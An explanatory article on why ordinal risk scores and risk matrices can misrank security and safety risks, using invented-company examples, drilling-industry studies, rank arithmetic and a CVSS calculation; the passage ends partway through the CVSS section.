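# Flaws of Ordinal Risk Scores and Risk Matrices in Security Decisions

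## What ordinal scores and risk matrices are

A risk matrix is a grid for rating dangers. One side lists categories of likelihood, the other lists categories of impact, and the cell where they meet gives a rating, usually a colour from green to red. Security teams, safety engineers and project managers use these grids to decide which risks to deal with first. The colours are often based on numbers. For example, someone rates the likelihood 3 out of 5 and the impact 4 out of 5, then multiplies them to get a score of 12. Since the mid-2000s, a number of decision analysts have argued that these ratings discard information, depend on arbitrary choices and sometimes rank the smaller of two risks higher. Graded levels are also used where the stakes are higher than in the usual corporate risk register. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels for protecting model weights,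 the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. This raises the question of how far the same objections apply to those levels.

### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

The US standards institute NIST treats risk as depending on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* ties likelihood to a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year. A probability means little without one, because almost anything is likely eventually. Every probability below is the chance of the event happening within one year, and impact is the money lost if it does. NIST also counts harm to reputation, individuals and the nation, but counting only money keeps the arithmetic simple.

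Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 10% yearly chance of losing $500,000 gives an expected loss of $50,000 a year. In any one year the company loses either nothing or $500,000, and $50,000 is the average over many such years or over many companies in the same position. If the size of the loss is uncertain, expected loss is the probability multiplied by the average loss given that the event occurs.

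Expected loss doesn't account for whether a company could survive the loss. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected loss, but the second could bankrupt a company worth $500 million, so a sensible board would pay more to avoid it. Expected loss is still a fair standard for checking scores, because it is roughly what they are meant to measure. For example, the rating method of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on secure software, starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact".

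### Four kinds of scale

A probability of 3% and a likelihood rating of 3 are different sorts of number. The standard account of the difference comes from Stevens (1946), *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. Stevens proposed that measuring is assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and that the rule determines which calculations make sense. He tested a scale by asking which changes to its numbers would leave it working just as well. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates the idea with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so a statistic worth using should remain valid when the units change from one to the other.

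| Scale | Example | Changes that do no damage | What the numbers then support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Counting cases, finding the most common class |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Also medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Also differences, means and standard deviations |
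| Ratio | Length, weight | Multiplying by a positive constant | Also ratios, such as "twice as much" |

On an interval scale such as Celsius, the ratio of two readings doesn't show how many times warmer one day is than another, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Readings of 20 and 10 degrees Celsius have a ratio of 2, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

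An ordinal scale guarantees only that a 4 is above a 3. If three people rate two risks from 1 to 5, and the first risk gets 1, 3 and 5 while the second gets 3, 4 and 4, the averages are 3 and about 3.7, so the second risk looks worse. Relabeling the five categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 is just as legitimate, because it keeps their order. The ratings become 1, 4 and 16 for the first risk and 4, 8 and 8 for the second. The averages are now 7 and about 6.7, so the first risk looks worse, even though nobody's judgment has changed. The second risk has the higher median under both numberings, as Stevens's table implies it should.

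Probabilities and sums of money are both measured on ratio scales, so they can safely be multiplied. Converting dollars to euros, for example, multiplies every expected loss by the same factor and doesn't change their order. Replacing rank numbers with others in the same order, however, can change the order of their products.

Stevens was less strict about this than some who cite him. He conceded that psychologists average ordinal data all the time and that "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results", and he attributed the error to unequal steps between the categories. Statisticians have also attacked the typology itself, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that current use of it ignores decades of such criticism. The fact that a risk score is ordinal therefore does not settle much about whether it can be usefully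 averaged. How unequal the steps are matters more, and one can often look this up for risk ratings because the category boundaries are frequently written down in percentages and dollars.

### Building a five-by-five matrix

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, divides the method into five phases, starting with choosing the factors. Once likelihood and impact are chosen, the remaining work is to rate, combine, colour, rank and act.

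An invented company faces four risks. The true yearly probability and loss for each are given in parentheses, though no real company could know them. Risk A is ransomware, where criminals lock the company's files and demand payment (18%, $9 million). Risk B is a leak of its data through a supplier (6%, $1.2 million). Risk C is phished accounts, where staff are tricked into handing over their passwords (55%, $120,000). Risk D is the theft of its core product design (0.9%, $2 billion).

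Rating comes first. The company needs bands, the ranges of real values that each category covers, and it adopts these:

| Category | Likelihood per year | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under $100,000 |
| 2 | 1–5% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 3 | 5–20% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 4 | 20–50% | $10 million to $100 million |
| 5 | Over 50% | Over $100 million |

JPT's *Risk management*, an oil industry article, notes that there is no scientific method for designing the category ranges and that many practitioners take them from their company's best-practice documents. Ransomware with an 18% likelihood and a $9 million impact falls into category 3 on both scales.

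The company multiplies the two category numbers to get a score between 1 and 25 for each cell. Adding the numbers is also common. Some grids instead assign a rating directly to each pair of categories. For example, the matrix in the US military standard MIL-STD-882C, which Krisper reproduces, rates each combination of five frequencies and four severities as "high", "medium" or "low".

Colouring divides the cells into groups that call for different responses. In the usual reading, as JPT gives it, green is acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red is unacceptable and requires mitigation. Here the company makes scores up to 5 green, 6 to 12 yellow and 15 or more red (no product of two numbers from 1 to 5 equals 13 or 14). The cut-offs are one more choice. With the four risks in their cells, the grid looks like this:

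| Likelihood ↓ / Impact → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 green | 10 yellow (C) | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4 | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3 | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow (A, B) | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2 | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| 1 | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 green (D) |

Ranking means sorting by score, which puts C first, A and B level behind it, and D last. Acting means working down that list. OWASP's general rule is to fix the most severe risks first, and it advises against spending effort on less important ones even when they are cheap to fix. The scores and the expected losses, computed from the same inputs, are these:

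| Risk | Probability per year | Loss | Ratings (likelihood, impact) | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ransomware | 18% | $9 million | 3, 3 | 9 | $1.62 million |
| B: supplier leak | 6% | $1.2 million | 3, 3 | 9 | $72,000 |
| C: phished accounts | 55% | $120,000 | 5, 2 | 10 | $66,000 |
| D: theft of the core design | 0.9% | $2 billion | 1, 5 | 5 | $18 million |

### Where the method is in use, and why people like it

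The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, credits the US military standard MIL-STD-882C and the joint Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360:1999 with encouraging many organisations and consultants to adopt risk matrices. He lists applications from highway construction to terrorism and climate risk. The military standard remains in use. Its 2012 edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, retains severity categories, probability levels and a risk assessment matrix, and covers equipment from design to disposal.

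The NIST guide is a common reference in computer security. The current edition, issued in September 2012, replaced one from 2002. It describes quantitative assessment, qualitative assessment with levels from "very low" to "very high", and semi-quantitative assessment, which gives the levels numbers whose meaning does not hold outside the assessment. On its sample scale for the severity of a vulnerability, "very high" corresponds to 96–100 or 10, "high" to 80–95 or 8, and "moderate" to 21–79 or 5. NIST regards the gap between 36 and 70 on such a scale as relatively significant and the gap between 70 and 71 as relatively insignificant. This comparison treats the distances between scores as meaningful, which an ordinal scale cannot support. NIST acknowledges that purely qualitative assessment has so few levels that comparing risks becomes difficult, and that different experts can reach significantly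 different results unless someone defines each level very clearly.

OWASP's method is more mechanical. The tester rates eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9, including the attacker's skill and how easy the flaw is to discover, and averages them. An average under 3 is low, from 3 to under 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The tester scores impact the same way, and a three-by-three grid combines the two levels into a severity from "note" to "critical". In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood averages 4.375, which is medium. The technical impact averages 7.25, which would make the flaw "high", but the business impact averages only 2.25, and OWASP uses that figure to rate the flaw "low". OWASP multiplies ratings too. For its 2017 list of the ten most serious web security risks, *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) describes rating factors from 1 to 3 and multiplying a likelihood rating by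 an average technical impact to get the ranking.

Much of the appeal of ordinal scores and risk matrices is that they help meetings run smoothly. OWASP promises that a rating system will save time and stop arguments about priorities. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices while listing their limitations, values them for keeping workshops on track and showing complicated risk data concisely, and thinks the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Ratings are also practical. Graves, writing for project managers in *Qualitative risk assessment*, prefers detailed quantitative analysis in principle but finds it often impractical, whereas a qualitative rating is always possible and usually much quicker. Some also hope that a simple, transparent method that needs little data is the one officials will actually use in a crisis. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative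 Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports this argument and rejects it.

These benefits may well be real, but almost none of them depends on the ranking being right. Cox found little rigorous research showing that matrices improve decisions.

### The line of criticism

The critique began with Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005), *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, which examined "high, medium, low" ratings of the risks of antimicrobial drugs for animals. It showed that even schemes that met apparently reasonable conditions could rate a smaller risk above a larger one and give the same label to risks many orders of magnitude apart. Cox's 2008 paper extended the argument to risk matrices in general. It found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%, and it worked out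 limits on how the cells can be coloured consistently. Douglas Hubbard, a consultant and author on measurement, made the case to managers in *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009). A blog post, eight2late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), quotes his judgement that scoring methods are the benchmark in at least some part of most large organisations. Hubbard and the security executive Richard Seiersen then wrote *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016, second edition 2023), which proposes replacing ratings with probability estimates from trained experts and computer simulation. Austin (2016) warmly recommended the first edition but found parts of it "frankly polemical", as if anyone who disagreed did not understand statistics.

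## Sorting risks into categories

The critics' objections start with the rating step, before anyone multiplies any scores. Once the 18% chance of ransomware has become a 3, nobody can recover the 18% from it. How much information is lost depends on how wide the bands are and where someone chose to set their edges.

### Range compression

Ransomware (risk A) and the supplier leak (risk B) fall in the same cell of the invented company's grid, although their expected losses differ 22-fold. Cox called this range compression.

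Risks at opposite corners of the cell differ even more than these two. A 5% chance of losing $1 million and a 20% chance of losing $10 million have expected losses of $50,000 and $2 million, which are 40 times apart. That is the product of the band widths, a factor of 4 for likelihood and 10 for impact. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance for people who assess military equipment, includes the same calculation for grids where each band is ten times the one below, so that risk varies by a factor of 100 within a cell. The ministry still accepts matrices as a coarse tool for an early sift, but warns against using them to check numerical risk targets or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues.

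Compression also hides improvements. Suppose the company buys better backups and the yearly chance of a ransomware loss drops from 18% to 6%. Expected loss falls by $1.08 million a year, but the risk score stays at 9. Cutting the chance of a supplier leak from 6% to 4% reduces expected loss by only $24,000 a year, yet it lowers that score from 9 to 6. A manager who judged the two projects by their scores would think that only the supplier project had reduced risk.

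### Bands with no upper limit

The "Over $100 million" category has no upper limit, so any loss above that figure gets a 5. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, 2014), the paper that the JPT article condenses, describes a typical drilling-industry grid with the same feature. The grid has six categories on each axis, and its top impact category starts at $20 million. A loss of just over $20 million therefore rates the same as one of $50 billion, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

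The lowest likelihood category, "Under 1%", similarly includes both 0.9% and one in a million. At the invented company, theft of the core design (risk D) has an expected loss of $18 million a year, yet it shares a green cell with a one-in-a-million chance of losing $101 million, which has an expected loss of $101 a year.

Adding another category doesn't fix the ranking. If the company splits its top impact band at $1 billion and gives larger losses a 6, risk D's score rises from 5 to 6, but D still ranks last of the four. The new top band also has no upper limit, a problem it shares with SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Krisper gives the example of the EU's energy labels for appliances, which ran from A to G until products improved beyond the best grade. Regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, then decided to rearrange the scale from A to G again. Krisper points out that a label in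 watts would have avoided this problem.

### Who sets the boundaries

The drilling grid comes from Pritchard, York and colleagues. Their *Drilling hazard management* (2010) recommends that a team adjust the axes to suit the project, agree on the percentages from its own experience, and keep the same grid for successive operations on a well as long as the values stay representative. This is sensible advice, but two competent teams could follow it and produce different grids, with no fact about drilling to show which is right. Thomas and colleagues found such differences in oil industry papers, one of which defined "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years.

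Even the general shape of the scale is a choice. Krisper compares several ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100 into five levels. An 18% probability is at level 1 with equal steps of 20, but at level 5 with logarithmic bands, where each upper edge is ten times the last and the top band runs from 10 to 100. A bell-shaped scheme, with its widest band in the middle, puts it at level 2, and the invented company's own bands put it at level 3. There are decent reasons for each scheme. For example, equal steps are easy to explain, and logarithmic bands separate small values without needing hundreds of levels.

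Some risks will lie close to the category boundaries, wherever those are set. Pritchard and colleagues give the example of losing drilling fluid in one section of a well, which could have three bad outcomes, including a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas). The probabilities are for this one event, not for a year. Thomas and colleagues calculated the scores by multiplying the category numbers. The last column shows each probability multiplied by their single figure for the loss.

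| Outcome | Probability | Loss | Ratings (likelihood, impact) | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | 5, 4 | 20 | $1.2 million |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | 3, 5 | 15 | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2, 6 | 12 | $2.5 million |

The scores rank the outcomes in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses. The blowout's 5% likelihood is also at the top of the 1–5% band. At 5.1%, its likelihood rating would be 3 and its score 18, moving it above the well-control problem, although its expected loss would rise by only 2%. Probably no one can estimate the chance of a blowout to a tenth of a percentage point.

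People who rate risks usually know where the category boundaries are, which can affect their ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that experts who know the grid may lean, consciously or not, towards estimates that attract less scrutiny from management. It also describes "accident splitting", where someone enters one danger as several smaller ones. If the invented company listed ransomware separately for each of four offices, at 4.5% each, every entry would have a likelihood rating of 2 and a score of 6. All four would rank below the supplier leak, though their combined expected loss would still be $1.62 million.

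### Uncertainty that doesn't fit in a band

Suppose the team can say only that the yearly chance of ransomware is between 3% and 30%, and the loss between $500,000 and $60 million. Likelihood could be category 2, 3 or 4, and so could impact. The risk could therefore belong in any of nine cells, with scores from 4 (green) to 16 (red), but the team has to pick one. If it picks 3 for likelihood, it enters the same number as a team with years of good data that is confident the chance is between 17% and 19%. Krisper makes the general point that a category replaces the rater's own range with a default one, which may be far too narrow or far too wide.

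The UK Ministry of Defence suggests plotting such a risk with error bars instead of as a single point, which keeps the uncertainty visible to managers. But scoring the risk or ranking it by score still requires choosing one cell.

Even when the probabilities are known, it can also be hard to decide which combination of likelihood and consequence to enter, because the same kind of event can be mild or disastrous. The ministry gives the example of a fire, which might hurt nobody or kill several people. Suppose there is a 17.5% chance of a ransomware attack costing $2 million and a 0.5% chance of one costing $254 million. The overall chance is still 18%, the average loss per attack $9 million, and the expected loss $1.62 million. The first attack would score 9 and the second only 5, which is green, even though the second accounts for 78% of the expected loss.

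### Moving the bands and watching the ranking

Thomas and colleagues tested how much the choice of bands matters by trying to find the best ones for the drilling grid. They kept the lowest category on each axis (1% or less, and $100,000 or less) and set the other bands with a multiplier, n. On the likelihood axis, category 2 runs from 1% to n%, category 3 from n% to n²%, and so on, with category 6 covering everything above n⁴%. The edges are at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16% when n = 2, and at 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81% when n = 3. The dollar bands work the same way. The researchers varied one axis at a time, with the other at its original bands, and recorded how the three outcomes ranked.

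On the likelihood axis the ranking changed twice between n = 2.15 and n = 2.25. Multiplying out the categories shows why:

| n | Top of category 3 | Top of category 4 | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problem | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 4.6% | 9.9% | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 4.8% | 10.6% | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 5.1% | 11.4% | 24 | 20 | 18 |

At n = 2.20, the upper limit of category 4 has risen above 10%, so the well-control problem drops from category 5 to category 4 and from first place to last. At n = 2.25, the upper limit of category 3 has risen above 5%, and the blowout drops from joint first to last. The rankings change even though the well is the same and the category limits have moved by no more than 1.5 percentage points.

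The dollar axis behaved better. With the usual numbering, where a higher number means a worse outcome, the order was the same at every n they tried. It was severe fluid losses, then the well-control problem, then the blowout, which is still the reverse of the expected losses. So a ranking can be perfectly stable and also wrong. (With the numbering reversed, so that 1 is the worst, the ranking depended on n on both axes.)

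This is one example with three outcomes, and the critics chose it. Two of the probabilities, 5% and 10%, are close to the edges that moved. Risks in the middle of their bands would keep their order through small adjustments like these. But people tend to use round numbers for both estimates and boundaries, so estimates probably fall near boundaries fairly often in practice.

### The lie factor

Thomas and colleagues also measured how much the scores distort the quantities behind them. They used a "lie factor" adapted from Edward Tufte, a writer on chart design, who argued that the size of a mark on a graphic should be proportional to the quantity it represents. The lie factor is the proportional change in the real value between two categories, divided by the proportional change in the category number. A lie factor of 1 means no distortion.

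In the drilling grid, impact category 3 runs from $250,000 to $1 million, with a midpoint of $625,000. Category 4 runs from $1 million to $5 million, with a midpoint of $3 million. Going from 3 to 4:

- the loss rises by (3,000,000 − 625,000) / 625,000 = 3.8, or 380%
- the category number rises by (4 − 3) / 3 = 0.33, or 33%
- the lie factor is 3.8 / 0.33, or about 11.4

The lie factor for a whole axis is the average of the factors across its categories. All nine published matrices examined have a lie factor above 1 on at least one axis. The mildest has 1 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The most extreme has 96 for impact and 5,935 for likelihood, mainly because its lowest likelihood bands are much narrower than the ones above them. An unlimited top band would make the factor infinite, so the calculation uses the second-highest category as the upper limit, which understates the distortion.

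The lie factor is a weaker argument than the band-width test because it assumes that people read a 4 as a third more than a 3. On a grid with tenfold bands, they could correctly read each step as "ten times worse", as they do with earthquake magnitudes. The International Maritime Organization's guidelines, which the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, work roughly like this and treat the combined index as a logarithm of the risk. The lie factor also varies with the step's position on the scale. In the invented company's grid, impact midpoints rise tenfold from category 2 to 3 and again from 3 to 4, but the lie factor is 18 for the first step and 27 for the second. The lie factor is more informative for grids like the drilling one, whose impact limits rise by factors of 2.5, 4, 5 and 4, because no single reading of the numbers is correct.

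### A survey of thirty papers

To see how people in the oil industry build matrices, Thomas and colleagues searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices". The search returned 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. From those 407, they kept the 68 that both promoted matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30.

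All 30 papers broke at least one of the rules Cox had proposed for keeping colours in line with expected loss. In eight of them, a rare but enormous loss could be yellow while risks with smaller expected losses were red. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a 5% chance of losing $250 million is yellow, with an expected loss of $12.5 million, while a 45% chance of losing $25 million is red, with an expected loss of $11.25 million. In 29 of the 30 papers, at least some categories had no numerical definition, which leaves raters more room to disagree. Thomas and colleagues' search found no paper that documented the known pitfalls of matrices.

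The survey includes only papers that recommend matrices, so it is good evidence of how advocates in one industry build them. It doesn't show that companies using matrices made worse decisions than they would have otherwise, and none of the surveyed papers measured that.

### Whether better categories would help

Some of these faults come from careless design. The original drilling grid had overlapping impact categories, $1–5 million and $2–20 million, so a $3 million loss fitted both, and Thomas and colleagues had to correct this before they could use it. A careful team can remove overlaps, put numbers beside every verbal label and space the bands evenly. Pritchard and colleagues also recommend finer grids, because more detail makes a matrix more valuable for ranking. Others defend matrices without disputing the flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, practitioners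 who heard Bratvold present the paper in 2013 replied that matrices were still good communication tools. He answered that matrices meant "having the wrong conversation" and that risk management was too important for simplicity to be the goal.

Finer bands do reduce range compression, and it is easy to work out by how much. Suppose a grid has to cover probabilities from 0.01% to 100% and losses from $10,000 to $10 billion, with every band spanning the same factor:

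| Factor covered by each band | Categories (likelihood × impact) | Cells | Largest ratio of expected losses within a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 6 | 24 | 100 |
| 3 | 9 × 13 | 117 | 9 |
| 2 | 14 × 20 | 280 | 4 |

Even with 280 cells, one risk can be nearly four times as large as another with the same rating. Finer categories make the jumps at the edges smaller but add more edges. They also make uncertainty harder to record. If a team puts the chance of ransomware between 3% and 30%, its estimate would span two of the tenfold bands but four of the doubling ones. Anyone who can choose reliably among 14 likelihood categories with numerical limits is already estimating a probability, so they could write down the estimate and its range instead.

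## Arithmetic on rank numbers

Even with perfect bands, a company would still have to combine two category numbers into one score, and neither multiplying nor adding them has a defined meaning on an ordinal scale.

### What a product of ranks stands for

Multiplying a yearly probability by a dollar loss gives dollars per year, but multiplying likelihood category 3 by impact category 3 gives 9, which has no unit. Krisper suggests replacing the numbers with the category names to show the problem. Multiplying "high" by "moderate" makes no sense, but the same operation written as 3 × 2 = 6 looks like ordinary arithmetic.

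People still read the results as quantities. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), an article on aviation safety, examines an example matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance that multiplies ranks. On that matrix, a "remote" event with "hazardous" consequences appears to be twice as risky as an "improbable" one with "major" consequences, though nobody has measured either. A nuisance that happens many times scores 10, while a possible event with serious injuries scores 9. That order could be right if the nuisance were frequent enough, but the ranks don't contain enough information to tell.

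Failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to find weak points in a product, extends the same calculation. It multiplies ranks from 1 to 10 for factors such as severity and how hard a fault is to detect to get a risk priority number. Krisper points out that better detection can cut this number drastically without making the hazard less severe. The severity scale also combines annoyances, lost functions and safety failures, so a step from 4 to 5 may not be comparable to a step from 8 to 9.

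### Renumbering the categories

The invented company's scores rank C (phished accounts) first, A (ransomware) and B (the supplier leak) tied for second, and D (theft of the core design) last. From largest to smallest expected loss, the order is D, A, B, C, so the scores rank the smallest risk first and the largest last.

The bands cause part of the trouble, but the numbering also matters. Suppose the company decides that 1 should be the worst category and 5 the mildest, a convention that Krisper lists among the usual options. Only the number labels change. C becomes 1 × 4 = 4, D becomes 5 × 1 = 5, and A and B stay at 3 × 3 = 9. The lowest score is now the worst, so D now ranks above ransomware instead of below it.

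Reversing a five-point scale changes a risk's ranks from i and j to 6 − i and 6 − j, whose product is 36 − 6(i + j) + ij. For A and D the ranks add up to 6, so the first two terms cancel and the products stay at 9 and 5. But low numbers now mean worse risks, so A and D swap places. The same happens to any two risks whose ranks have the same sum but different products, and to some pairs with different sums. Of the 300 pairs of distinct cells in a five-by-five grid, 28 change order when the numbering is reversed.

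Reversal is only one option. Wolters Kluwer notes that the numbers 0, 5, 37, 40 and 103 would serve as well as 1 to 5, because they keep the same order. The table applies several numberings to both axes, and multiplies as before:

| Numbers for categories 1 to 5 | A | B | C | D | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 5 | C, then A and B, then D |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (low is worst) | 9 | 9 | 4 | 5 | C, then D, then A and B |
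| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | A, B and C, then D |
| 0, 5, 37, 40, 103 | 1,369 | 1,369 | 515 | 0 | A and B, then C, then D |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 | C, then A, B and D |

The same ratings produce five different rankings, and none matches the expected losses. The two numberings that start at zero also have a problem that Krisper describes, which is that a zero on one axis makes the score zero however extreme the other rating is. Here, an $18 million-a-year risk scores zero.

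A different numbering can work. If impact categories are numbered 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 while likelihood stays at 1 to 5, D scores 10,000, A and B score 300, and C scores 50, which is the right order apart from the tie. This works because the company's impact bands rise about tenfold at each step, so the new numbers are roughly proportional to dollars.

### Adding and multiplying give different answers

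Adding the ranks gives C a 7 and the other three a 6. One advantage of adding is that reversing both scales preserves the order, because each sum becomes 12 minus itself. Numbering the categories from 0 to 4 also preserves the order, because it lowers every sum by 2. Numbers with uneven steps can change the order. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, D's sum is 17 while A and B each get 8, so D no longer ties with them.

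The choice between the two operations alone can decide the ranking. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* gives an example that Cox and colleagues first proposed, in which a terrorist might use either of two biological agents. Each agent gets a number from 1 to 6 for three properties, such as how easy it is to obtain, how easily it spreads and how much harm it does. A 1 or 2 counts as low, a 3 or 4 as medium, and a 5 or 6 as high.

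| | Ratings | Labels | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 3, 3, 6 | medium, medium, high | 12 | 54 |
| Agent Y | 4, 4, 4 | medium, medium, medium | 12 | 64 |

Judged by the labels, X is the greater threat, but adding the numbers makes X and Y equal, and multiplying them makes Y the greater threat. (The article misprints X's product as 36, but this does not change the order.) If low, medium and high meant exactly 1, 2 and 3, X would rank higher under both addition and multiplication. The article concludes that such arithmetic is safe only if nothing varies within a category. This is a restrictive condition, and if it held, the labels would lose little information.

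Whether the underlying quantities add or multiply is a question of fact, and the answer differs between harms. Likelihood and impact multiply, because expected loss is probability times loss. That is presumably why multiplying their ranks looks natural, but a likelihood rank of 3 and an impact rank of 5 aren't the probability and the loss, so the formula doesn't justify multiplying them.

### Logarithmic bands

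Defenders of the arithmetic reasonably point out that the bands can be designed to make adding ranks meaningful. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, builds a matrix with logarithmic axes and argues that it separates hazards of widely varying size better than a matrix with equal steps. If each step up a scale multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, the rank is roughly the logarithm of that quantity. Adding two ranks then gives roughly the logarithm of the quantities' product, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

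How rough this is can be worked out exactly. Let every band on both axes span a factor k, and let p₀ and L₀ be the bottom edges of the lowest likelihood and impact bands. A risk in likelihood category i has a probability from p₀ × k^(i−1) up to p₀ × k^i. A risk in impact category j has a loss from L₀ × k^(j−1) up to L₀ × k^j. Multiplying the lower edges together and the upper edges together, and writing s for the sum i + j, gives:

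expected loss lies between p₀L₀ × k^(s−2) and p₀L₀ × k^s

A risk with score s therefore has an expected loss below p₀L₀ × k^s, the lowest possible for a risk with score s + 2. So if two scores differ by two or more, the risk with the higher score is always larger. If they differ by one, their ranges of expected loss overlap, and the lower-scored risk can be larger by a factor of nearly k. Two risks with the same score can differ by a factor of nearly k².

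The tenfold grid from the previous section, with four likelihood and six impact categories, is a convenient test. It starts at 0.01% and $10,000, so p₀L₀ is $1. A score of 6 means an expected loss between $10,000 and $1 million a year, a 7 means $100,000 to $10 million, and an 8 means $1 million to $100 million. The four risks come out like this:

| Risk | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Sum | Product | Expected loss per year |
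|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: theft of the core design | 2 | 6 | 8 | 12 | $18 million |
| A: ransomware | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 | $1.62 million |
| B: supplier leak | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | $72,000 |
| C: phished accounts | 4 | 2 | 6 | 8 | $66,000 |

Adding the ranks puts all four risks in the right order, with a tie between two of nearly the same size. Multiplying the same ranks wrongly ties D and A. The success of adding suggests that much of the error in the original grid came from uneven bands. In that grid, a step up in impact meant about a tenfold increase, while the likelihood bands above the lowest spanned factors of only 2 to 5. Adding the original ranks treated both kinds of step as equal.

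Scores one point apart can still rank two risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of losing $9 million scores 6 and has an expected loss of $810,000, while an 11% chance of losing $1.1 million scores 7 and has an expected loss of $121,000. This reversal requires the lower-scored risk to be near the top of both its bands and the higher-scored risk to be near the bottom of both of its own. The four distances from those band edges, measured in bands on the logarithmic scale, must add up to less than one. If risks were spread evenly within their bands, the probability would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. Real risks aren't spread so evenly, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. Narrower bands make these errors smaller, but the 1 in 24 doesn't depend on k.

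The guarantee also requires every band to have a defined upper and lower limit, so it fails if the top band is open-ended, like "Over $100 million", or if a boundary is undefined. ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics, adds three ranks that Krisper describes as logarithmic: severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). A total of 6 or less requires no special safety measures, and totals of 7, 8, 9 and 10 give safety levels A, B, C and D. But exposure rank 2 means "a few times a year" for most drivers and rank 3 means "once a month or more often" for an average driver, so a situation that occurs six times a year fits neither. Choosing one rank over the other can change the safety level, and Krisper estimates that dropping from level D to level C halves the development effort.

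Adding is at least the right operation for those ranks. Ratings of 2, 2 and 2 add up to 6, while ratings of 1, 4 and 2 add up to 7 and reach level A. Both sets multiply to 8, so a standard based on products would give them the same level.

The logarithmic reply assumes that the scale is more than ordinal. If its steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, the ranks carry information about distances, and Stevens's objection to adding them mostly no longer applies. The matrix still loses precision within each cell, and users may still be tempted to multiply the ranks.

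### How CVSS turns categories into a number

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used score in computer security, is more elaborate than any of these grids. It rates the severity of a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. A US government advisory council commissioned it in 2003, and FIRST, an international forum of security response teams, has maintained it since 2005. In a 2022 NIST report, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues examined version 3.1, which FIRST released in 2019.

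An analyst using version 3.1 picks a category for each of eight properties. Seven of the choices become numbers:

| Property | Categories and their numbers |
|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.2 |
| Complexity of the attack | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Action needed from a user | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
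| Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (one choice each) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eighth property, scope, is whether the attack can spread beyond the vulnerable component. If it can, two of the privilege numbers change, and the score comes from a different version of the equation that includes a term raised to the 15th power.

Take a flaw that an administrator on a neighbouring network could use to take over a machine completely, with no spread beyond it. The calculation has three steps:

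- Impact is 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.915, multiplied by 6.42, which gives 5.87.
- Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.90.
- The two add up to 6.77, which rounds up to 6.8.

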